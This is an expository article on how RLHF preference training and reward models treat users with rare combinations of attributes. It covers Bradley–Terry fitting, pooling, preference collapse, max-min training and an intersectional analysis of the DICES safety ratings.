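# How Alignment Training Behaves on Rare Combinations of User Attributes

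## Preference training and rare combinations of user attributes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its responses are better. Users differ in age, country, education, health, first language and many other attributes, and most combinations of these attributes appear rarely or never in the preference data. For example, the data may include many people who are elderly, many who live in rural areas and many who write in a second language, but nobody with all three traits.

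A *cell* is one full combination of attribute values, as in a statistical table. A *rare combination* is a cell with few or no observations in the data, even if each of its attributes is common. It is hard to tell whether RLHF works badly for people in such cells, because a group with too little data for training usually also has too little for evaluation.

### From choices to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method of preference training that became standard. OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into the more helpful InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses gives six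 pairwise choices, and ranking nine gives 36.

OpenAI used these choices to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model responded to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifted the language model toward responses with high scores. Researchers call the language model at this stage the *policy*, because it amounts to a rule that gives a probability to each possible response.

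The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another reward. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if a rater picks A and 1.31 if a rater picks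 B. Fitting the model to a choice of B pushes the two scores closer together.

A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that training pushes hard toward high scores tends to end up with responses that score well for bad reasons. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Training then maximizes

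$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

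That solution matters for users with little coverage in the training data. With $\tau = 0.5$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to its rival by about 7.4. A one-point mistake in the reward model has the same effect. Where the reward model scores two responses equally, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, so the policy keeps any tendencies from earlier training.

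Lambert describes RLHF as one of several methods now used in this stage of training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, though it is still the main method for learning from preferences. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the choices, a method called direct preference optimization. This method keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Liu and colleagues explain, so most of the assumption's consequences apply to it too.

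### Raters and users

A *rater* is a person whose judgments of responses are used in training or evaluation, and a *user* is the person talking to the model. They are often different people. The contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what a stranger wanted from the text alone, and they could not see where the response would end up. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to limit costs, most comparisons were judged by only one of them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe a public dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held their own conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies, so each rater was also the user. The dataset links every score to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later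 set of experiments on the same data, few datasets do this.

A rater's attributes shape what the reward model learns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports a conversation in which a person proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully agrees. The exchange was called unsafe by 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. A reward model trained on ratings from only one of these groups would have learned to judge the reply differently depending on which group it was.

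The *user context* is the information about a user's attributes in the policy's input. It may be explicit ("I am 78 and live alone") or something the policy can infer from spelling or subject. If a 30-year-old rater judges a response to this 78-year-old user, the judgment counts toward both a young rater's cell and an old user's cell. A preference dataset therefore has two sets of cells, one for raters and one for users, and a combination of attributes can be common in one set and absent from the other.

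Three questions follow, and it is easy to run them together:

- **Whose preferences does the model learn?** The standard Bradley–Terry setup has no term for who is choosing. Liu and colleagues note that it treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, and they ask whether the target should be an average, a separate reward for each subgroup, a personal one, or some robust compromise. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the average may be the wrong target: for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group.
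- **How well does the model serve a user with given traits?** This concerns what the user gets, such as advice that is correct, safe and intelligible to that person.
- **How precisely does anyone know the answer to either?** A cell with five ratings may be getting excellent service or dreadful service, and five ratings will seldom settle which.

A shortage of elderly raters, for example, means that training included few elderly people's preferences. Elderly users may still get good answers if younger raters judged well on their behalf. Checking this requires evidence from or about elderly users, and a precise estimate is hard to get.

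### How cells multiply

Six attributes with four possible values each define $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons spread evenly across them would have about 24 for each.

Real datasets are not spread evenly across combinations of user attributes. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and six independent attributes, each with four values that take 70, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the data. The combination with the most common value of every attribute then receives about 11,800 comparisons. A combination with the rarest value on three attributes and the most common on the other three receives about four. Even with these quite ordinary proportions, nearly half of the possible combinations (1,985 of 4,096) are so rare that their expected count is below one.

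The number of comparisons also overstates how many kinds of people the data covers, because each rater supplies many comparisons. Forty contractors can represent at most 40 of the 4,096 combinations of rater attributes, or under 1%. Even PRISM's 1,500 participants could represent at most 37%. Kirk and colleagues recruited for variety, but their sample still had only 106 participants aged 65 or over and 31 Muslims. If age and religion were unrelated in the sample, about two participants would be in both groups, and about one of those would be a woman.

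Subgroups also shrink quickly in health records. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, which included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. The data contained only 32 subgroups of gender, age and race or ethnicity, far fewer than 4,096, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Herlihy and colleagues observe that analysts commonly drop groups this small or merge them into a category such as "other", so the report doesn't show any harm specific to those groups.

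### Main effects and interactions

Having no data on some combinations of attributes would matter much less if the effects of the attributes were always additive. A developer could then estimate the effect of age from all older people and the effect of language from all second-language speakers, and add the two.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, made the best-known argument that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can face treatment that neither group faces as a whole. The paper introduced this idea, now known as intersectionality, by examining how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued a company that had hired no Black women before 1964 and had later laid off all those it hired after 1970. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired white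 women, and it refused to consider race and sex together because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court let the plaintiff use only statistics about Black women, a sample too small to prove her claim. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, applied the argument to machine learning. They tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The systems' overall error rates ranged from 6% to 12%, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 21% to 35%.

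The results for IBM's system make a convenient two-by-two table. The averages are simple averages of the cells.

| Error rate (%) | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 0.3 | 7.1 | 3.70 |
| Darker skin | 12.0 | 34.7 | 23.35 |
| Average | 6.15 | 20.90 | 13.53 |

A *main effect* is the difference in outcome associated with one attribute, averaged over the others. Here the main effect of gender is 14.75 percentage points (20.90 minus 6.15), and that of skin type is 19.65. An *interaction* is the part of a cell's outcome that the sum of the main effects does not predict. Adding half of each main effect to the overall average gives 30.7% for darker-skinned women. The observed figure is 34.7%, so the interaction in that cell is 4 points.

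The small four-point figure comes from a calculation that already uses the results for darker-skinned women. An auditor facing an empty cell would have photographs of only the other three groups. The rate is 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women, and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both differences to 0.3% gives a forecast of 18.8% for darker-skinned women. The true rate is almost twice that.

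A forecast of this kind also depends on the scale of measurement. The Bradley–Terry model adds rewards in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If the auditor does the same sum in log-odds, the forecast is 78%, which is far too high instead of far too low, partly because the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men reflects only about one error. A claim that an interaction exists therefore means little unless it specifies a scale. Some interactions appear on both scales. For Face++, another audited system, skin type made almost no difference to error rates among men (0.7% for darker skin and 0.8% for lighter) but a very large difference among women (34.5% and 6.0%). On either scale, the auditor would have expected an error rate of only 5% or 6% for darker-skinned women.

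An *additive model* contains main effects and no interactions. Homan and colleagues start from one in their study of safety ratings, which adds a fixed amount to a baseline for each demographic group the rater belongs to. For six attributes with four values each, an additive model needs 19 numbers, while a model that lets every combination differ freely needs 4,096. The additive model also yields a prediction for combinations that nobody in the data has, but that prediction is accurate only to the extent that the interactions are small.

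### Ways of sharing data between cells

Statisticians distinguish three ways of estimating something for many groups. *No pooling* estimates each group from its own data. *Complete pooling* combines all the data into one estimate shared by every group. *Partial pooling* estimates each group from its own data and the other groups' data, relying more on the other groups when the group has little data of its own.

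For the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data, no pooling relies on their six records alone. Complete pooling uses all 5,000 records and treats these women as average patients. Partial pooling can combine their six records with data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

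## What pooled preference training does to a rare combination

Preference training can disadvantage users with a rare combination of attributes at several stages. In the simplest case, the reward model has no information about who is choosing.

### One reward model for everyone

Suppose a cell supplies 1% of the comparisons between two kinds of response, A and B. People in the cell choose A 10% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 80% of the time. The pooled rate is

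$$0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.80 = 0.793$$

A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses can at best fit this 79.3%. It scores A above B by $\ln(0.793/0.207)$, or about 1.34, for every user. Its ranking matches 10% of the choices made in the cell and 80% of those made outside it.

The model's overall accuracy is 79.3%. A model that ranked B first for the cell and A first for everyone else would agree with 90% of the cell's choices, and its overall accuracy would be 80.1%. Getting the cell's ranking wrong therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of overall accuracy is about 1.3 points, so a developer who looked at nothing else could easily miss the error. Training also puts little pressure on the model to correct it, because fitting both groups perfectly would lower the average loss only from 0.510 to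 0.499, or about 2%.

More data with the same mix of people would not help, because 79.3% is the true pooled rate. The ranking would flip only if the cell supplied more than about 43% of the comparisons, which would bring the pooled rate below half. Rarity alone does no harm here, because the pooled model would serve people in the cell just as well if they chose A 80% of the time, like everyone else.

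Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data, a single reward model fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. With two groups, the distance between that average and a group's own preferences is the disagreement between the groups times the other group's share. In the example this is $0.70 \times 0.99 = 0.693$, the gap between 79.3% and 10%. For any number of groups, they derive a lower limit on the error in the reward model's parameters $\phi$:

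$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ fits the pooled data, $\phi_u^*$ fits group $u$ alone, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, and $D$ caps the size of the reward model's features. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between group $u$'s preferences and those of some reference group, minus the largest distance from that reference group to any other group.

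They then carry the error over to the policy. Their "impossibility result" is a lower limit on how much reward group $u$ loses when it gets the pooled policy instead of the best policy for itself:

$$\text{loss} \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\lambda$ depends on how varied the features are, and $L$ depends on the smallest probability the policy gives any response. The proof squares the first limit to derive the second, so $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should also be squared here, but the published formula omits the square. The corrected limit is smaller but still above zero.

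The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the data is unlimited, and that one group stands out as the most distant, since otherwise $\epsilon$ is not positive. The limit applies to that group and does not cover other small groups. The factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.90 for a group with 10% of the data and 0.99 for a group with 1%, so going from small to rare hardly changes the limit. The limit depends much more on how far the group disagrees with the others. The theorem concerns a reward function with no information about the group, so the limit need not apply to a reward model that reads the user context.

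Pooling causes further trouble when there are three or more possible responses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model does not follow that model. For example, suppose half of the raters put A 3 points above B and C, which they like equally, and the other half like A and B equally and put both 3 points above C. The pooled rate is 73% for both A over B and B over C. A single Bradley–Terry model that fits those two rates would predict 88% for A over C, but the true pooled rate is 95%. No single set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

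Shirali and colleagues show that training reaches a compromise by ranking each response by its Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers it to an alternative drawn from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. In one of their examples, with two equally common types of rater and three responses, raising the third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. Borda counts can also favor a response that few people care for. If one third of raters strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones, the medium summary ranks first.

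Shirali and colleagues favor ranking responses by average reward instead, which gives weight to how strongly people feel. But anonymous comparisons carry very little information about strength of feeling in a rare cell. If people in the 1% cell chose A 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, their reward gap in favor of B would triple, from 2.2 to 6.9, but the pooled rate of choosing A would move only from 79.3% to 79.2%. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. An approximate correction is possible if the dataset pairs each comparison with another by the same rater, so developers have a reason to record who made each choice even when they want only one model.

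### Experiments with majorities and minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested what happens as one group becomes rarer, using GPT-4 to play two groups of raters. One group preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups and measured its accuracy on each group separately. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training mixture.

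| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

Minority accuracy falls by 28 points between the first row and the last, while weighted accuracy ends slightly higher. Most of the fall comes between 1:1 and 2:1. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the pooled ranking goes against a group with opposed preferences well before that group becomes rare.

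The gap was wider in *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which assigned each user one of five preference types. Three types were rare (5% of users each) and two were common (25% and 60%). A pooled reward model reached 71.7% accuracy overall and 78.8% on the common types, but only 31.5% on the rare ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy that low means the model learned the majority's ranking and applied it to people who often hold the opposite one. The gap was smaller on a second dataset, where the minority was the 15% of users with the least widely shared preferences. Accuracy there was 87.9% for the majority and 56.7% for the minority.

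*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small simulation with 60 artificial raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One reward model for all of them was 46.9% accurate, while separate models for three clusters of raters reached 67.9%. The paper describes this as a majority dominating minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so rarity cannot be the cause. The test set had only about 240 comparisons, so 46.9% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The simulation is better evidence that a single reward model can fail when preferences are incompatible than that small groups suffer most.

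Averaging over groups instead of over comparisons is one remedy for misleading headline figures. *MixDPO* (2026) reports both kinds of average for subgroups of raters, because weighting by frequency can mask poor alignment for groups with little data. Equal weighting works for a handful of education levels, but with thousands of attribute combinations, most with few or no test comparisons, the average would be mostly noise.

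### Adding up the effects of attributes

A reward model that receives the user's attributes can in principle score the same response differently for different people. It can still fail on a combination missing from the training data. Suppose response A advises a user to see a specialist in person and response B advises a phone appointment first. Younger people in cities are evenly split between the two. Being over 65 adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A, and so does living in a rural area. But for rural users over 65, the specialist is a long drive away, and their true log-odds are −0.5.

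A model with an interaction can represent this pattern:

$$\text{log-odds of A} = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + c\,x_1 x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 for users over 65 and 0 for others, and $x_2$ is 1 for rural users and 0 for others. The true values are $a = 0$, $b_1 = b_2 = 0.5$ and $c = -1.5$. If the data include no older rural users, $x_1 x_2$ is zero in every record, so every value of $c$ fits the data equally well. A model that has learned only the main effects in effect sets $c$ to zero. For older rural users, it predicts log-odds of 1.0, or a 73% preference for A, when the true figure is 38%.

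Additive extrapolation is accurate when the interaction is close to zero on the log-odds scale, for instance because age and location affect the choice for unrelated reasons. It fails when the combination creates a reason that neither attribute creates alone, such as the long drive in this example. If the interaction is small, say $c = -0.2$, the true preference for A would be 69%, and the additive prediction of 73% would still rank the responses correctly. An estimate from ten of the cell's own comparisons would have a standard error of about 15 points, so the additive prediction would usually be closer. The predicted ranking is wrong here only when $c$ is below −1, so how often additive extrapolation misranks responses in practice depends on how large interactions are among real raters.

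Modern reward models are language models with a scoring layer, and nothing restricts them to main effects. One trained on a lot of text about rural medicine may give a sensible score for a 78-year-old farmer even if its preference data included no comparisons from one. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives some support for this. It left out one axis of difference between personas (descriptions of a user) during training, then tested the model on the unfamiliar personas. On most axes, performance did not differ significantly between familiar and unfamiliar personas. However, generalizing to a new kind of persona is a different task from predicting an interaction between two familiar attributes.

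Zhao and colleagues tested three reward models designed to adapt to individual users. On rare preference types, two of them were 30.9% and 33.7% accurate, about the same as a model that didn't adapt to users (31.5%). The third, which learns a numerical profile for each user, reached 69.7%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the two failures to the training objective, which still adds up the loss over all users, so common preferences dominate what the model learns. A reward model can therefore receive information about a user with rare preferences and make little use of it.

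These experiments bear only indirectly on rare combinations. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the amount of data from a combination of attributes while keeping each attribute common. Such an experiment would keep plenty of older users and plenty of rural users in the training data, but include only 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons from older rural users. It would then measure how well the reward model and the policy serve older rural users, both when the interaction between age and rural residence is small and when it is large.

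Experiments with a majority and a minority are weaker evidence about crossed cells because no other group provides partial information about the minority, as in a dataset with ten PhD-level raters for every hundred others. Older rural users, by contrast, share their age group with older city-dwellers and their location with younger rural users, and data from those groups may help or mislead. The experiments also build in strong disagreement between the groups, which real cells may not have. They probably overstate the harm to a cell whose preferences are nearly additive, and they don't test what happens to a cell with a large interaction.

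### A separate model for each cell

Giving each cell its own reward model removes both the averaging and the need for extrapolation, but each model then has only its own cell's data. If 100,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 4,096 cells, each cell gets about 24. For the older rural users who choose A 38% of the time, the standard error of an estimate of that rate is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons from the cell, about 10 points with 24 comparisons, and 24 points with four. If the developer ranks first whichever response won more often and breaks ties at random, the ranking is wrong 11% of the time with 24 comparisons and 32% of the time with four.

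This calculation is optimistic because it assumes everyone in the cell judges the same pair of responses. A reward model has to score new responses to new prompts, and 24 comparisons usually cover up to 24 different prompts. The typical error of a reward model with $d$ adjustable weights, trained on $n$ comparisons, is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 weights and 24 comparisons, there are more unknowns than observations, so the data alone cannot determine the model.

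Methods that impose fairness between groups run into the same limit. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train a reward model under the constraint that its probability of ranking the preferred response higher should be about equal across demographic groups. They prove a cap on how far the trained model can violate the constraint. More computation shrinks two of the three terms in the cap. The third is proportional to

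$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the smallest group and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the smallest group shrinks from 10,000 examples to 100, this term grows tenfold, and for an empty cell there is no guarantee at all.

Choi and colleagues note that their method extends to intersectional groups such as married Asian women. To keep the constraints manageable to compute, they compare every group with one reference group. For 4,096 cells, that means 4,095 comparisons instead of about 8.4 million. Reducing the number of comparisons does not change $n_{\min}$.

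A specialized model can work well for a group with a moderate amount of data. Zhao and colleagues took a reward model trained on all users and trained it further on minority users only. Accuracy on the rare preference types rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, but accuracy on the common types fell from 78.4% to 49.4%. A developer would need to know which group a user belongs to before choosing a model, and that information is often missing. Their method, PAFO, trains a single model to imitate the right specialized model for each training example. It reached 74.5% on the rare types and 78.7% on the common ones, keeping part of the specialized model's gain without reducing accuracy for the majority. Because each specialized model started from the pooled model, the result does not show what a model could learn from a rare group's data alone.

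### How the policy amplifies a preference

A reward model's error reaches users through the policy, and this step can make it much larger. Because the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, its odds between A and B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $p$ is the share of choices that favor A according to the reward model. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, so that $p/(1-p)$ is 4, and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With a penalty weight $\tau$ of 1, the policy's odds are also 4 to 1, and it gives A 80% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one.

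Users in the cell with 1% of the comparisons get poor results at either setting. At a weight of 0.1, the pooled rate of 79.3% becomes odds of about 680,000 to one for A, so these users, who prefer B 90% of the time, will practically never get it. Errors from additive extrapolation grow in the same way. For the older rural users, predicted log-odds of 1.0 become odds of about 22,000 to one for A, whereas a correct reward model would have led to odds of about 150 to one for B. Amplification helps the users in a cell when the reward model predicts their preferences correctly and the policy can identify which cell they belong to.

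Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which the policy practically disregards a minority preference, *preference collapse*. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. At a penalty weight of 0.1, a preference of more than 70% for one response becomes a probability of more than 99% that the policy gives it. With no penalty, a response that 51% of people prefer would appear every time.

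Restoring the weight to 1 does not fully solve the problem, because the starting model already favors some responses over others. If it produces A 10% of the time, an 80% preference for A yields odds of $4 \times 1/9$, and the policy gives A 31% of the time. Such imbalances are common. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one response in the pair nearly all of the probability. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and shrinks as the response gets longer. Stopping training early reduces the distortion somewhat but leaves the training target unchanged.

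The proposed correction is a different penalty, which makes the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. Training maximizes $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$ over all possible responses, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$, $r_i$ is its reward and $R$ is the penalty to be found. At the optimum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ has the same value for every response. For the policy to match the preferences, $r_i$ must also equal $\ln \pi_i$ plus a constant. Together, these conditions give a differential equation whose solution is $R(\pi) = -\ln \pi$, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\ln \pi$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Training therefore rewards variety instead of closeness to the starting model, and an 80/20 preference in the reward model remains an 80/20 split in the policy's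 responses.

The pure version produced poor text. Most strings of words are nonsense, and without a link to the starting model, little keeps the policy from producing them. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a measure of how unpredictable its text is that is usually low for fluent writing, rose from about 7 to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new penalty only to responses with high enough probability under the starting model, and keep the standard penalty for the rest.

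This conditional version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to preserve variety.

Matching is also the wrong goal for some prompts. If only 80% of raters recognize the correct dose of a drug, the policy should still give that dose every time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Even for those prompts, matching a pooled reward model reproduces the pooled average. In the running example, every user would get B about 21% of the time, including people in the cell who prefer it 90% of the time.

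### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to change the average itself. Their method first learns a separate reward function for each group, without needing to know who belongs to which. It assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats. The policy then maximizes the reward of whichever group is currently worst off:

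$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and moves the policy toward that group's preferences.

In a first experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training of GPT-2, a small model, produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment.

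The second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2 and pairs of groups with conflicting tastes, such as the elementary-school and PhD-level groups. GPT-4 judged how often each trained policy beat the original model. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio, the win rate on the minority's criterion was 45–46% for all three pairs, so training may have left the minority worse off than no preference training. The max-min method raised those rates to 55–60%, and its rates for the majority were also slightly higher. Because the test used only 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the agreement between the three pairs is more persuasive than any single figure.

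Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the worst-group objective. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. In the running example, if the zero point of each group's rewards is midway between A and B, and we ignore the penalty for drift, the max-min policy gives A half the time. Adding 1 to the majority's rewards for both A and B lowers that to 22%. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem.

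The objective also gives a cell with 1% of the data as much say as everybody else, which some people would regard as fair and others as a large burden on 99% of users. It depends on a good estimate of each group's reward, and according to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the max-min method serves a minority worse as its share of the data falls. With thousands of cells, the one with the lowest estimated reward would often be a cell whose estimate was too low by chance, rather than one that the policy serves badly.

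Averaging rewards avoids the problem of zero points but does little for a rare cell. In the running example, the average reward favors A by 1.35, almost the same as the pooled model's 1.34. Any policy that treats all users alike has to trade off the cell's preferences against everyone else's. A policy that uses the user context can give A to most people and B to the cell, if its reward model has a usable estimate of what people in the cell prefer.

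## Whether people at intersections judge differently

An additive model can substitute for missing data on a rare combination of attributes only if those attributes interact little in real people's judgments. The most direct evidence on this comes from raters who judged chatbot replies for safety, and it is mixed.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Homan and colleagues analyzed ratings now public as DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). The data cover 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation, and the 252 raters produced 101,286 conversation-rater pairs. For each conversation, a rater answered 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The overall rating was unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", and unsure if no answer was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure".

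The ratings came in three phases. In the first two, raters in the United States and India judged the same 990 conversations. In the third, 104 Americans, recruited for balance in gender, age and race or ethnicity, judged 350 new ones.

The analysis assumes that behind each rating lies a continuous score for how unsafe the reply seemed. Below one threshold the rater answers "safe", above a second threshold "unsafe", and between them "unsure". The score of rater $i$ for conversation $j$ is

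$$s_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + (\text{attributes of rater } i) + \text{noise}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rater's personal harshness, $\gamma_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to people in general, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This is a Bayesian multilevel model: it treats the raters' $\alpha$ values as draws from a common distribution, does the same for the conversations, and returns a range of plausible values for every quantity.

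Homan and colleagues fitted three versions. The null model has no attributes. The linear model adds race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and phase, each with its own fixed shift, so it is additive in the sense used above. The intersectional model also includes interactions between race or ethnicity and each of the other four. It has no interactions among those four, such as between gender and age, and no three-way interactions.

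| Model | Predictive fit | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | −56,412 | 0 | 0.588 |
| Linear | −47,374 | 0.281 | 0.604 |
| Intersectional | −47,349 | 0.297 | 0.604 |

Predictive fit here is the sum of the log probabilities of all ratings, each computed from a model fitted without that rating. Values closer to zero are better. Marginal R² is the share of variation associated with the attributes and phase alone, and conditional R² also includes the rater and conversation terms.

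The large jump from the null to the linear model is probably misleading. Race was missing for 44 of the 252 raters, and the software normally drops incomplete records. The score is a sum over ratings, so dropping a sixth of them would bring it about a sixth closer to zero, which is roughly the jump in the table.

The intersectional model improves the sum by only 25 over the linear model. Spread over about 100,000 ratings, that raises the typical probability of a correct prediction by about 0.03%. Homan and colleagues concede that the two models had "roughly the same predictive power".

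This is a weak test of additive models, although the result appears to favor them. When the model predicts one held-out rating, it has already been fitted to about 400 others from the same person, so the personal term $\alpha_i$ already accounts for most of that person's harshness, whether or not an interaction caused it. A test suited to rare cells would hold out everyone in a cell and predict their ratings from the other cells.

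Marginal R² is a better measure of whether people at intersections judge differently, because it leaves out the personal terms. Including interactions raises it by 0.016 but adds 49 coefficients, 14 of which concern the phase of data collection. A second set of models, fitted to the conversations that experts had graded for severity, used severity in place of phase. In these models, interactions improved predictive fit by only 4 to 6 points. Marginal R² rose from 0.273 to 0.291 in one version and fell from 0.274 to 0.266 in another.

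### One marked interaction and many vague ones

Some individual interactions were nonetheless large. According to Homan and colleagues, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Their published coefficients give these scores relative to White men, for the first phase:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0.24 |
| East Asian | −0.14 | −0.66 |

Adding the separate effects of being East Asian and being a woman would put East Asian women about 0.1 above White men, but the fitted value is 0.66 below. The interaction is therefore −0.77, with a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.08. For a typical first-phase conversation, the fitted chance of an unsafe rating is 2% for an East Asian woman and 9% for a White man.

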